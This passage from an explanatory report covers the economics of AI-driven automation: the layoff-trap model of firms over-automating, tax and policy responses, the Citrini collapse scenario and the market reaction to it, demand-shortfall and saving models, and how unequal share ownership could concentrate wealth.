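If the firms could decide together, they would count all the lost sales and not just their own:

cooperative rate = (s − ℓ) / k

The gap between the two is

gap = ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

(If either formula gives a rate below 0 or above 100%, the firm stops at that limit.) With the numbers in the example, the results are:

| Who decides | Share automated | Owners' gain per task | Workers' income per task |
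|---|---|---|---|
| All firms together | 35% | 0.061 | 0.755 |
| Each of two firms | 52.5% | 0.046 | 0.633 |
| Each of five firms | 63% | 0.022 | 0.559 |
| Each of very many firms | 70% | 0 | 0.510 |

The last two columns are averages over all tasks, automated or not. Workers' income was 1 before automation, and it includes what laid-off workers earn or receive elsewhere.

At 70% automation, the owners are no richer than if they had replaced no workers. Automation saves them 0.49 per task (0.7 × 0.7), but friction costs 0.245 and lost sales cost another 0.245.

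The cooperative rate is best only for owners. A planner who also cared about workers would automate less. In the example, a planner who gave workers' income a fifth of the weight and profits the rest would stop at 17.5%, and one who gave it a third would automate nothing.

### Why foresight doesn't help

Suppose the managers of all five firms have read the paper and know that 35% would be best for them jointly. Each one still has to choose, and the firm's gain per task depends on what the others do:

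| | Other four automate 35% | Other four automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm automates 35%** | 0.061 | −0.017 |
| **This firm automates 63%** | 0.100 | 0.022 |

Automating 63% earns a firm more in both columns. If its rivals hold back, a firm that automates more gets the savings while they bear most of the lost sales. If its rivals automate more, a firm that holds back still loses sales because of their layoffs, and it saves less. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to hold back changes nothing unless someone can enforce it.

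The problem gets worse when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. Suppose AI costs 0.7 per task and there is no friction. Each automated task saves 0.3 but reduces sales by 0.35, so the firms would jointly prefer not to automate at all. Yet if there are two or more firms, each automates everything, and they all end up poorer than before.

Rivals sometimes cooperate without an agreement, as the two petrol stations did when each could see and match the other's price. Falk and Tsoukalas think automation is different because firms can't easily observe how much of its work a rival has automated. Automation is also hard to reverse, so punishing a firm that cheats wouldn't undo what it had done. Their argument seems right for a large industry, though perhaps less so for two or three firms that announce their layoffs.

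In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, the essayist John Ganz (2026) describes the model's idea as Marx's concept of coercive competition in the language of conventional economics. Marx thought competition forces firms to do things that are rational for each of them but damage the economy they all depend on.

### More competitors and better AI

More competition widens the gap because each firm bears a smaller share of the sales lost through its own layoffs. With one firm there is no gap, since a monopoly bears the whole loss. With two firms the gap is 17.5 percentage points, and with very many it is 35. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the problem to be worst in industries with many small competitors, and less severe among dominant technology companies. This is a weak argument for monopolies, which can do harm in other ways, such as by charging high prices.

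If AI only gets cheaper, the equilibrium and cooperative automation rates rise by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. The gap widens if AI produces more per task than a person does, because a firm that automates more than its rivals then has more to sell and takes some of their customers. This gives every firm another reason to automate, but when they all do, their market shares don't change.

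Suppose five firms had sales of 1.2 per task before automation, and AI produces 10% more per task than people do. The firms would automate about 70% of tasks instead of 63%, while the cooperative rate would still be 35%. Automating that much would wipe out the owners' gain, as having very many competitors did in the first example.

### Six policies

Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies against the gap. Applied to the five firms, their formulas give these results:

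| Policy | Share automated | Cooperative rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| Retraining that doubles η to 0.6 | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Universal basic income | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| Workers receive all the profits | 58% | 35% | 23 |
| Four of the five firms agree to hold back | 42% (members) | 35% | 7 |
| Tax of 0.28 per automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

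*Retraining* helps because workers who find good new jobs keep spending. It narrows the gap without reducing automation, since automation does less damage when workers recover more of their lost income. The gap would close if they recovered all of it. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, because each firm would get only a fraction of the extra sales.

A *universal basic income*, an equal payment to everyone, raises a firm's sales by the same amount no matter how much the firm automates. It makes people better off but gives firms no reason to keep workers. It might even widen the gap if higher sales attracted new competitors.

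*A tax on profits* fails for a similar reason. If the government takes 30% of profits, the firm keeps 70%, and the choice that gives it the most profit before tax still gives it the most after tax.

Profit-sharing turns some profits back into sales, because workers spend part of their share on the industry's products. But even if workers received all the profits, the gap would shrink only from 28 points to 23. Firms also wouldn't share profits voluntarily, because with five firms, each would get back in sales only a tenth of any extra money it gave its workers.

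*Agreements between firms* work only if every firm joins. If four out of five firms join, the fifth still automates 63%, and each member could raise its own profit by leaving. Bargaining between a firm and its own workers doesn't solve the problem, because most of the lost sales fall on other firms, which take no part in the bargaining.

*A tax per automated task* closes the gap because it raises the cost of each decision to automate. A firm already bears 0.07 of the 0.35 in lost sales, and the tax charges it the other 0.28. Its remaining saving is 0.35, so it stops automating at 35%. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm their decisions do to others.

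The tax raises 0.098 per task. Owners are better off than without the tax only if the government returns more than about 60% of this revenue to their firms. So the tax can benefit both owners and workers, but probably not if laid-off workers receive most of the revenue, as Falk and Tsoukalas would prefer. However, using the revenue to replace lost wages would reduce the lost sales, and so the tax needed.

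In May 2026, Tax Research UK, a British economics blog, quoted a version of the abstract in which "only" such a tax can eliminate the excess. The version Ganz quoted in August omits "only". The weaker claim fits the model better, because fully replacing lost wages would also eliminate the excess, as would a law capping automation at 35%.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

In Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry. In an extension, if owners of the five firms spend half their profits there, the equilibrium automation rate falls from 63% to 58%. If they spend 90%, it falls to 45% and most of the gap disappears, but owners are unlikely to spend that much in a single industry.

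Layoffs might lower wages enough that firms would keep some workers instead of automating their jobs. In an example with seven firms, Falk and Tsoukalas let the wage fall by up to half as automation spreads. The firms then automate 44% instead of 65%, and the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 18. But lower wages also mean that people who keep their jobs can buy less.

Falk and Tsoukalas model a single industry. They think this understates the problem, because laid-off workers also cut their spending elsewhere. But owners may spend or invest their extra profits in other industries, which would have the opposite effect. Determining whether the whole economy could shrink requires modelling all of it.

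In the basic model, automation doesn't change how much the industry makes, so prices fall when customers spend less. Suppose again that sales were 1.2 per task before automation. With very many firms, automating 70% of tasks cuts sales to 0.955 per task and prices by about 20%. Workers' income falls by 49%, so they can afford about 36% less of what the industry makes. Customers whose income comes from elsewhere pay about a fifth less for the same goods.

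Falk and Tsoukalas measure losses by adding up wages and profits in money terms, which leaves out what those customers gain. They acknowledge that this understates the benefit to consumers when AI raises output, but it also leaves out the benefit of lower prices in their basic model. Their claim that everyone loses therefore applies to the industry's workers and owners, but not to all of its customers.

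Citrini Research, an investment research firm, describes a scenario in which layoffs and falling spending reinforce each other with "no natural brake". In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht replies that prices are the brake, because when supply rises, prices fall and people buy more. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, lower prices reduce the loss of purchasing power but don't eliminate it, because each firm still bears only a fraction of the sales lost through its layoffs.

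### Do laid-off workers find other work?

The size of the problem depends most on η, the share of lost wages that workers replace. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, expects that share to be high. In *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), ITIF argues that if cable installation needs fewer electricians, those no longer needed can do other work and total output rises. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), also from ITIF, adds that technological change has never caused a lasting fall in the overall demand for labour. Both articles are about other proposals, but they challenge the same assumption about η.

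Falk and Tsoukalas accept that past technologies often led eventually to better-paid work. But they argue that workers laid off in earlier waves suffered large and lasting losses of earnings, and that there is little evidence yet that AI will be different.

Both sides could be right. A laid-off electrician might earn less for the rest of his career while somebody else gets a well-paid job building data centres. Firms' sales depend on the total income of all their potential customers, which studies that follow laid-off workers don't measure. These studies are strong evidence that layoffs hurt the people involved, but weaker evidence that firms as a group lose customers.

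Falk and Tsoukalas expect η to rise as people retrain and new occupations appear, so the right tax would shrink over time. They say the effect may still be too small to detect. They suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, because a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits.

Another argument for slowing automation doesn't depend on lost sales. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi concluded that firms automate too fast because they ignore the harm to workers with little money to fall back on. They thought automation should happen half as fast, according to Dartmouth's *Study* (2022).

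### Could a government collect the tax?

Advisor Perspectives' *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) argues that it is nearly impossible to design a policy that discourages AI from replacing workers without also discouraging AI that helps them, because most jobs are bundles of tasks. Software that writes a nurse's reports automates one task and gives her more time for patients. A government would also have to know which tasks firms had automated before it could charge them for each one. A reader of Tax Research UK's summary of the paper doubted that anyone could calculate a tax based on the people a company had not employed.

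Falk and Tsoukalas answer that a tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records that rival firms never see. They also argue that a rough tax would bring much of the benefit of an exact one, because the loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual tax and the ideal one. In the example with five firms, half the ideal tax would remove three-quarters of the loss. At twice the ideal rate, though, firms would automate only 7% of tasks, and the total loss to owners would be as large as with no tax, even if they got all the revenue back.

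Taxing AI itself would be simpler. In an article for The American Prospect, US congressman Greg Casar proposes taxing AI providers, with a higher rate for AI that big corporations use. If providers passed the tax on, it would make automation more expensive, as a tax per task would. But to have the same effect in the example, it would have to raise the cost of AI from 0.3 to 0.58 per task. It would also fall on AI that helps workers without replacing them.

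Casar also argues that the present tax system rewards automation, because employers pay payroll tax on workers but not on software. MIT Sloan reports an estimate that the United States taxed labour at an average of about 25% over several decades, while the rate on equipment, software and buildings fell to 5% in the 2000s and 2010s. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, rejects the claim that the tax code favours capital over labour. The layoff trap would exist even if labour and capital were taxed equally, but a tax advantage for machines would make it worse.

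If only one country taxed automation, firms might automate abroad instead. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination, or import charges like those some governments use for carbon emissions.

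## Could the whole economy shrink for lack of buyers?

The whole economy could shrink for lack of buyers if wages collapsed and nobody else spent enough to make up for workers' lost spending. The layoff trap covers only one industry, but economists have built models in which the whole economy shrinks. These models require conditions that are hard to meet, and the US economy was growing quickly in late 2026.

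### The Citrini scenario

The best-known story of such a collapse is Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026). The firm published it on 22 February but wrote it as if looking back from June 2028. It calls the story a scenario, not a prediction:

1. AI coding agents become so good that companies can write their own software or demand discounts from suppliers. Software companies lose revenue, lay off staff and spend part of the savings on AI.
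2. Other companies with many office workers do the same. At first, profits and share prices rise.
3. AI shopping agents compare every price, so delivery apps, estate agents, insurers and card companies lose much of their income from fees.
4. Laid-off office workers take worse jobs, which pushes down pay there too. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver. People who still have jobs save more in case they are next.
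5. Companies that sell to consumers lose sales. They buy more AI to protect their profits, and lay off more people.
6. Software companies default on their loans, which hurts the life insurers that hold them. Lenders begin to doubt that even well-paid borrowers can repay their mortgages.

By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2%, US share prices have fallen 38% from their peak in October 2026, and labour's share of GDP is 46%, down from 56% in 2024. Federal tax revenue is 12% below forecast, while more people need help.

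Citrini argues that falling sales wouldn't slow spending on AI, because companies would be buying it to replace labour. In its example, a company that spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by $15 million.

Of the $30 million the staff lose in this example, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and $15 million goes to the company's owners or, through lower prices, to its customers. Total spending falls only if the recipients spend less of this money than the staff would have.

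Layoffs alone also wouldn't produce some of Citrini's numbers. In the scenario, office workers do about 75% of discretionary spending (spending on things people can do without), and a 2% fall in their employment cuts that spending by 3% to 4%. If the laid-off workers had spent as much as the average office worker and then stopped all such spending, it would fall by only 1.5%. The rest of the fall would have to come mainly from people who still had jobs but spent less because they were afraid of losing them.

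The 38% fall in share prices would cut US consumption by only about $300 billion, or roughly 1% of GDP. US households own about $40 trillion of shares, and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, gives a standard estimate that each dollar of lost share wealth cuts consumption by about two cents.

### How the stock market reacted

The scenario turned a debate among technologists and economists into a near-term worry for investors, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). The next day, a Monday, the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones fell 1.7%. But President Trump had also just raised his newest tariffs from 10% to 15%, as CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) reports.

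DoorDash and American Express, which Citrini had named, each fell more than 6.5%, according to The Edge Singapore. IBM's 13% fall had a separate cause. Anthropic had said that its Claude Code software could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. The investment firm KKR fell almost 9%. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* notes that shares in such firms were already under pressure because Blue Owl, a competitor, was restricting withdrawals.

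Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests this may have been the first AI sell-off caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economist Noah Smith argues that analysts who follow Visa and Mastercard had probably thought about AI before a blogger mentioned those companies. He thinks traders took fright and sold the same shares together. If so, the fall in share prices is evidence that investors were nervous, but weak evidence about the economy.

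### Where would the money go?

Citrini calls the machines' output "Ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the rest of the economy. Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), a reply from a large trading firm, objects that measured output can't keep rising while demand collapses, because GDP can rise only if some part of final demand rises too.

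The objection is correct, but GDP can still look healthy for a few months before companies cut production, because the national accounts count unsold goods as investment in inventories. The accounts also balance in a recession, when output, income and spending all fall together. In Citrini's scenario, GDP is falling by the first half of 2027, so the objection refutes the idea of Ghost GDP but doesn't rule out the recession.

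Citadel Securities also lists what a lasting collapse would require: much faster adoption of AI, almost complete replacement of workers, no government response, very little new investment, and unlimited growth in computing. It thinks the cost of computing would naturally slow automation. If every company automated at once, they would bid up the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. This effect gets weaker if better chips and software keep lowering the cost of each task.

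The economist Tyler Cowen rejects the idea of a demand shortage in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026). He asks where AI companies' revenue would come from if most people couldn't afford things. He expects prices to fall until people can buy the extra output, and notes that lower prices make people's savings worth more. He also thinks the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, could still increase spending by creating money.

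AI companies could earn much of their revenue from other companies, so high revenue wouldn't prove that most people were buying. Falling prices also hurt people with debts. A household that earns $60,000 a year might spend $18,000 of it, or 30%, on its mortgage. If wages and prices both fell by a fifth, the household would earn $48,000 but still pay $18,000, or 37.5% of its income.

The journalist Josh Barro suggests that families might use the money AI saves them to take better holidays, renovate their homes or replace their cars sooner. That spending would create jobs, though often in different industries. Brian Albrecht argues more generally in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that most economic shocks set off reactions that dampen them. In his view, anyone who predicts a spiral needs to explain why those reactions would fail, and Citrini never does.

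### Fish, coconuts and demand

Noah Smith complains that Citrini has no explicit economic model, so readers can't check its assumptions. Imas provides such a model in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*

He begins with an island that has 100 workers and 10 owners. The workers catch fish and pick coconuts with the owners' nets and ladders, and spend everything they earn. Each owner consumes 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to coconuts and may be better off, because fish are cheaper. When machines take over the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but they produce only 200 because that is all the owners want.

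The workers could go back to fishing by hand, unless the owners kept them off the beach. One of Imas's readers also pointed out that somebody has to make the coconut harvesters, and would earn wages for it.

In his model of a whole economy, companies produce only what people will buy:

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − marginal propensity to consume)

Baseline consumption is what people buy whatever their current income. The marginal propensity to consume is an average for the whole economy, weighted by who gets the income. Imas assumes that workers spend 0.9 of each extra unit and owners 0.2:

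| | Before advanced AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 5% |
| Average propensity to consume | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100 | 40 ÷ 0.765 = 52 |

Output falls by almost half, even though the economy could produce much more than before, because each purchase leads to fewer further purchases. Before, one unit of baseline consumption became income for somebody, who spent 0.62 of it. That became somebody else's income, and so on, for a total of 2.6 units of output. Afterwards, one unit of baseline consumption leads to only 1.3 units of output.

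### How much more would people have to buy?

To keep output at 100 with a labour share of 5%, baseline consumption would have to rise from 38 to 76.5. Imas assumes that it rises only to 40, even though prices fall by 30%, because people already have most of what they want.

Suppose instead that people spend the same amount of money on baseline goods as before. With prices 30% lower, they can buy 54 units instead of 38, and output falls to 71. For output to stay at 100, prices would have to halve. Lower prices therefore limit the fall in output, as Cowen and Albrecht argue, but in this model, preventing it entirely requires prices to fall a long way and people to want the extra goods.

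The same formula gives the labour share below which output shrinks:

| Baseline consumption after AI | Output shrinks if the labour share falls below |
|---|---|
| 38 | 60% |
| 40 | 57% |
| 52 | 40% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 76.5 | 5% |
| 80 or more | Never |

Imas argues that the labour share might have to fall a long way before the economy shrank. The table supports this only if people buy much more as prices fall. In his example, where baseline consumption rises to 40, the economy would shrink if the labour share fell from 60% to just below 57%.

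A fall in the labour share to 5% would be far outside past experience. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) puts past declines at about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, a drop of 55 points would take at least 275 years. AI could cause a much faster decline, but even the paper's largest scenario lowers the European Union's labour share by only 8 to 10 points. In Imas's formula, baseline consumption would have to rise by about 18% to offset a 10-point fall.

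In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40% if automation creates no new tasks for people, and at about 60% if new tasks balance the lost ones. At 40%, baseline consumption would have to rise by 37%, from 38 to 52. That would take growth of about 17% a year over two years, or about 1.6% a year over twenty.

The outcome therefore depends on how much more people would buy. Imas uses artificial light as an example of satiation, the point at which people want no more of something. Its price fell 40,000-fold between 1800 and the 1990s, but people didn't use 40,000 times as much. A reader replied that use per person did rise about 13,000-fold. If so, people spent about a third as much on light as before and could spend the savings on other things. Satiation with one product can shrink an industry, but the whole economy shrinks only if people have had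 enough of nearly everything.

### When saving doesn't become investment

In the basic model, any money owners don't spend disappears. In a real economy, banks and funds usually lend that money to companies that buy machines. If people want to save more than companies want to borrow, interest rates fall, and projects that would lose money at 5% interest become profitable at 2%.

Imas defines the natural rate as the interest rate that would balance saving and investment with the economy producing all it can. A shift of income from workers to owners raises saving and so lowers this rate. If it falls far enough, actual interest rates may be unable to follow, because few people will lend at −4% when they can keep cash at 0%.

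Companies then borrow less than people want to save. Sales and incomes fall until people can no longer afford to save more than companies invest. Economists call this kind of demand shortage secular stagnation when it lasts for many years.

Falling prices make this problem worse. If prices fall by 3% a year, cash gains 3% in buying power each year, and even an interest-free loan costs the borrower 3% in real terms. Cowen expects falling prices to restore spending, but they could also discourage borrowing, unless the central bank kept prices from falling by creating money.

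Imas adds investment to his example, starting at 15% of output. After the labour share collapses, investment would have to exceed 50% of output to keep output at 100. He calculates that output would instead fall to about 37. Companies that sell less order fewer machines, so machine makers sell less too. His figures imply that baseline consumption is about 23 in this version and that companies keep investing 15% of their shrinking output, since 23 ÷ (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) is about 37.

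The weak point is the assumption that companies would have little worth investing in. If machines could build more machines, investment might pay unusually well, and the natural rate would rise instead of falling. Output can even keep growing without human customers if owners reinvest, as in the steel and robot economy. The stagnation trap can occur only if owners want nothing more, now or later, and see no other use for additional machines.

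### Why Imas expects slower growth instead

Imas thinks weak demand could hold back growth from AI but probably wouldn't reverse it. He expects labour's share of income to fall gradually, because people will keep an advantage in work that requires physical presence, trust or human judgment under the law.

He also doubts that rich owners would run out of things to want, since AI might lead to new products such as treatments that extend life. Owners would spend money on these products, which would give companies a reason to invest in making them.

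His last reason is that he expects voters would demand more social insurance, shorter working weeks or a share in the profits before GDP started to fall. This is plausible in a democracy, although Kulveit and colleagues worry that gradual disempowerment would leave governments with less need to listen to voters.

### The slower route through saving

An economy can also shrink because people save too little. Imas summarises "Robots Are Us", a model of this by Seth Benzell and colleagues. In the model, low wages leave each generation with less to save, and so with fewer machines, even though there is no shortage of buyers.

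In the model, people work when young and live on their savings when old. The economy makes two products. "Corn" stands for goods that machines and software can make, and "prayers" for services that need people, such as therapy. Some workers write software, or "code" in the model's terms.

Problems begin when code lasts longer. Suppose coders write 10 units per generation. If none survives into the next, the economy always has 10 units. If 70% survives, the stock builds up to about 33, of which 23 is old. At first, coders earn more because their work lasts. But as old code accumulates, companies have less reason to pay for new code. Coders move into services, and pay falls there too.

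Lower pay then reduces saving. For example, young people might earn 60 and save half, which buys 30 worth of machines. If automation moves 20 from their wages to retired owners, who spend it all, the young earn 40, still save half, and can buy only 20 worth of machines. Sachs gives the same explanation in *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times*. Young people mostly own their labour and save, while older people own most of the financial wealth and tend to spend it.

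In one simulation, people save little, and the share of code that survives each generation rises from zero to 70%. National income first grows by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below where it started. Wages fall by 25% and the stock of machines and buildings by 65%. Benzell and colleagues call this "immiserating growth", because better technology leaves later generations worse off. When people save much more, the same change makes them permanently better off.

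The size of the improvement matters too. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) found that in some versions of its model, a small rise in robots' productivity leaves people worse off in the long run, while a large one leaves them better off.

These declines would be slow enough for families and governments to react, since one period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years. Owners who saved part of their profits, or left them to their children, would also help replace workers' savings, as in the breakaway example.

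Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. In this model, automation lowers consumption and the capital stock if few people own the gains, workers struggle to move into skilled jobs, and existing equipment quickly becomes obsolete. Automation raises both if ownership is broader, productivity gains are larger, and less equipment becomes obsolete.

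The bad case relies on harsh assumptions. At the level of automation companies choose, around half the maximum, equipment loses about 18% of its value a year instead of 6%. Bayraktar calls this case a stress test. He also estimates that the present US economy is near the boundary between the good and bad cases, but he uses rough proxies, so the estimate is weak evidence about where the economy will go.

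### The labour share and jobs in late 2026

A collapse in demand would require the labour share to fall, and in the US it is falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports another record low of 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026. On a broader measure from the Commerce Department, workers' pay and benefits also fell, to 49.6% of gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

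Most of the decline in the US labour share came before AI agents. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) describes a speech in which the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. An Axios chart shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010.

This long decline is also a mild test of Imas's model. In his formula, a fall from 60% to 49%, about as large as the US decline since 2000, would shrink output by 17% if nothing else changed. US output grew instead, so other spending more than made up for the decline. But that spending had 26 years to grow, and it might have much less time if AI causes the next decline.

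By late 2026, events had matched Citrini's story only in part. US businesses outside farming increased output at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter without an increase in hours worked. But productivity was only 2.4% higher than a year earlier, while Citrini expected the fastest growth since the 1950s. Real hourly pay rose 0.7% over the year, although Citrini expected it to fall for most of 2026. One strong quarter can't show whether AI was responsible, and manufacturing productivity fell.

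The evidence on jobs that AI could do is mixed. There were 11% more job advertisements for software engineers in February 2026 than a year earlier, according to Citadel Securities. Vivek Haldar, a software engineer, contrasts this with starkly different data from Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on how many people work in jobs exposed to AI.

Both could be right, because job advertisements show vacancies, not how many people are employed. A company that lays off ten junior programmers and advertises for two senior ones contributes to both trends.

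Noah Smith wrote early in 2026 that AI had not yet detectably harmed the job market as a whole. But serious losses in a few occupations can barely change the overall figures. If jobs exposed to AI were 5% of the total and a tenth of them disappeared, employment would fall by only 0.5%, even if none of the displaced workers found other work.

### Who is spending the money?

Owners have been gaining income. Corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion, or 9%, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Popular Information. Whether this weakens demand depends on what companies and shareholders do with the money.

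Citrini Research says the top 10% of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending. If this is right, layoffs among well-paid office workers would hurt shops more than the same number of layoffs among lower-paid workers. But many well-paid workers also own shares and could gain from higher profits.

The figure also can't show whether rich households spend a smaller share of their income, as Imas's model assumes. If the top 10% also receive half of all income, they spend the same share of it as everyone else. Even the average share they spend wouldn't show how much of an extra $1,000 they would spend. To measure that, economists would need to follow the same households as their incomes changed.

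### AI investment and circular revenue

AI investment is large enough to matter for demand. Citadel Securities put it at $650 billion, or 2% of GDP, in early 2026. Its contribution to growth depends on how much it has risen. A rise from 1.5% to 2% of GDP in a year, for example, would add roughly half a percentage point to growth, less whatever companies spent on imported chips.

That figure isn't enough to work out how much of the growth in late 2026 came from AI. The national accounts don't list AI separately, so an estimate depends on which computers, buildings and software someone counts as AI spending. That spending may also have replaced other investment, since total private investment was a slightly smaller share of GDP in 2025 than in 2024.

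Some AI revenue may be circular, meaning that AI companies and their suppliers pay one another with money they have invested in one another. Suppose ordinary customers pay an AI company $30 billion. The AI company pays a cloud company $50 billion for computing, and the cloud company pays a chipmaker $40 billion for chips. The AI company covers its $20 billion shortfall with an investment from the chipmaker. Together the three companies report $120 billion of revenue, but only a quarter of it comes from outside the group.

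No official statistic measures how much of AI companies' revenue is of this kind. Estimating it would require tracing both sales and investments between companies, because a sale from one AI company to another is ordinary if paying customers eventually cover the cost.

If the chipmaker in the example stopped investing, the AI company could pay for only $30 billion of computing, and the other two companies would lose sales. This could cause a recession if enough companies depended on such deals. But investors invest because they expect people and ordinary businesses to become paying customers later, so circular revenue is better evidence of a possible bubble than of an economy that no longer needs human buyers.

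## Would owning shares protect people's purchasing power?

Owning shares would protect the purchasing power of people who own enough of them, as long as they keep the shares and courts continue to enforce their ownership. When income moves from wages to profits, shareholders who lose wages gain from their shares. But most people own few shares or none.

### Who owns the shares

Shares are much more unequally spread than pay. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, give these figures for the shares in public companies that US households held in 2023:

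| Households, by wealth | Part of all shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares, and about a quarter have no net wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares.

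If the same split applies to the roughly $40 trillion of shares that US households own, the poorest half own about $6,000 per household. A 5% annual return on that is $300 a year. To replace a $50,000 wage, a household would need $1 million in shares, about 170 times as much.

Returns could be far higher if machines built more machines. Trammell told Patel that even a little saving would then help a lot. If $6,000 doubled every year, it would pass $1 million within eight years. But a household with no wages that needed $30,000 a year would spend the $6,000 in less than three months. A household with $100,000 could spend $30,000 a year and still get richer. Small savings therefore help most if the high returns come well before the layoffs.

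About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes. A home saves its owner rent, but Trammell and Patel doubt that automation would make an ordinary house much more valuable. Such a house isn't used to make or run AI, and most of its value comes from the building, which ages, or from being near other people.

Young people would be worse off, because they now save from their wages. Without wages, they would have only what their parents or the government gave them. Anyone who spent their capital would also find it almost impossible to earn it back.

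### Why inequality might keep growing

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but would be right about a fully automated economy.

In the past, there were too few workers to make full use of new capital. Each new machine added less than the last, as a fiftieth oven would in a bakery with ten bakers, so returns fell and wages rose. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If the elasticity is 0.5, 10% more capital per worker cuts capital's income relative to labour's by about 9%. If it is 2, the same increase raises capital's relative income by about 5%. Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates are well below 1, so capital's share of income has tended to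 fall as the rich saved more.

Machines that replace workers completely would remove this correction. Trammell and Patel suggest that if everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Unequal returns would widen the gap further. If two families start with equal wealth and reinvest everything, one at 20% a year and the other at 15%, the first is eight times as rich as the second after 50 years. Rich investors can already buy into private companies that small savers can't. These companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. AI might reverse this trend by making it easier to value such companies or to pool small savings.

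People's attitudes to risk also affect how much they end up owning. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 100% or lose 60% each year. Someone who invests everything typically loses 20% every two years, even though the average return is positive, while someone who keeps a third of their money in it and the rest in cash typically gains about 7%. The Kelly rule, a formula for the stake with the fastest long-run growth, gives a third in this case. Trammell and Patel expect the people who invest roughly this way, save the most and start out richest to end up owning nearly everything.

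The income gap between rich and poor countries could also stop closing. Poor countries have tended to catch up by importing machines and methods that make their workers more productive. If production no longer needs workers, a country's income will depend mainly on how much capital it starts with.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

People's share of the world's wealth could fall without anyone becoming poorer. One commenter on Critch's production web post argued that businesses that only accumulate wealth would overtake everyone else very slowly, because people would need to consume only a small part of their fast-growing income.

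The argument is easy to check. If everyone earns the same return, a person's wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income they save. When other people's wealth has grown G times, theirs has grown

G^(s/S) times

where s is the fraction they save and S is the fraction that others save. With others saving 99%, and no taxes, the results after 10,000-fold growth are:

| Fraction of income saved | Growth in wealth | Share of total wealth, compared with the start |
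|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100% |
| 95% | 6,900 times | 69% |
| 75% | 1,070 times | 11% |
| 50% | 105 times | 1% |
| 0% | none | 0.01% |

Someone who saved 95% would lose 31% of their share, not about half, as the commenter thought. Losing half would take 28-million-fold growth. The 95% saver would also be consuming about three and a half times as much as a 99% saver who had started with the same wealth.

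An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 310 years to grow 10,000-fold, but one that doubles every year takes only a little over 13. Taxes and wars would probably change people's shares more than a small difference in saving would.

Saving 95% of investment income is realistic only for people who are rich or earn very high returns. A retired couple with $1 million and a return of 5% would receive $50,000 a year and might need all of it, which would put them in the bottom row. If the return rose to 100%, they would receive $1 million and could save 95% of it without cutting their spending.

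Critch replied that the danger was a different one. People who wanted to keep their influence would invest in the fastest-growing companies or copy them, which would strengthen companies that pursued only growth. The commenter asked why such companies would grow faster if people with other aims could save nearly as much. The arithmetic supports the commenter unless those companies have some advantage besides saving.

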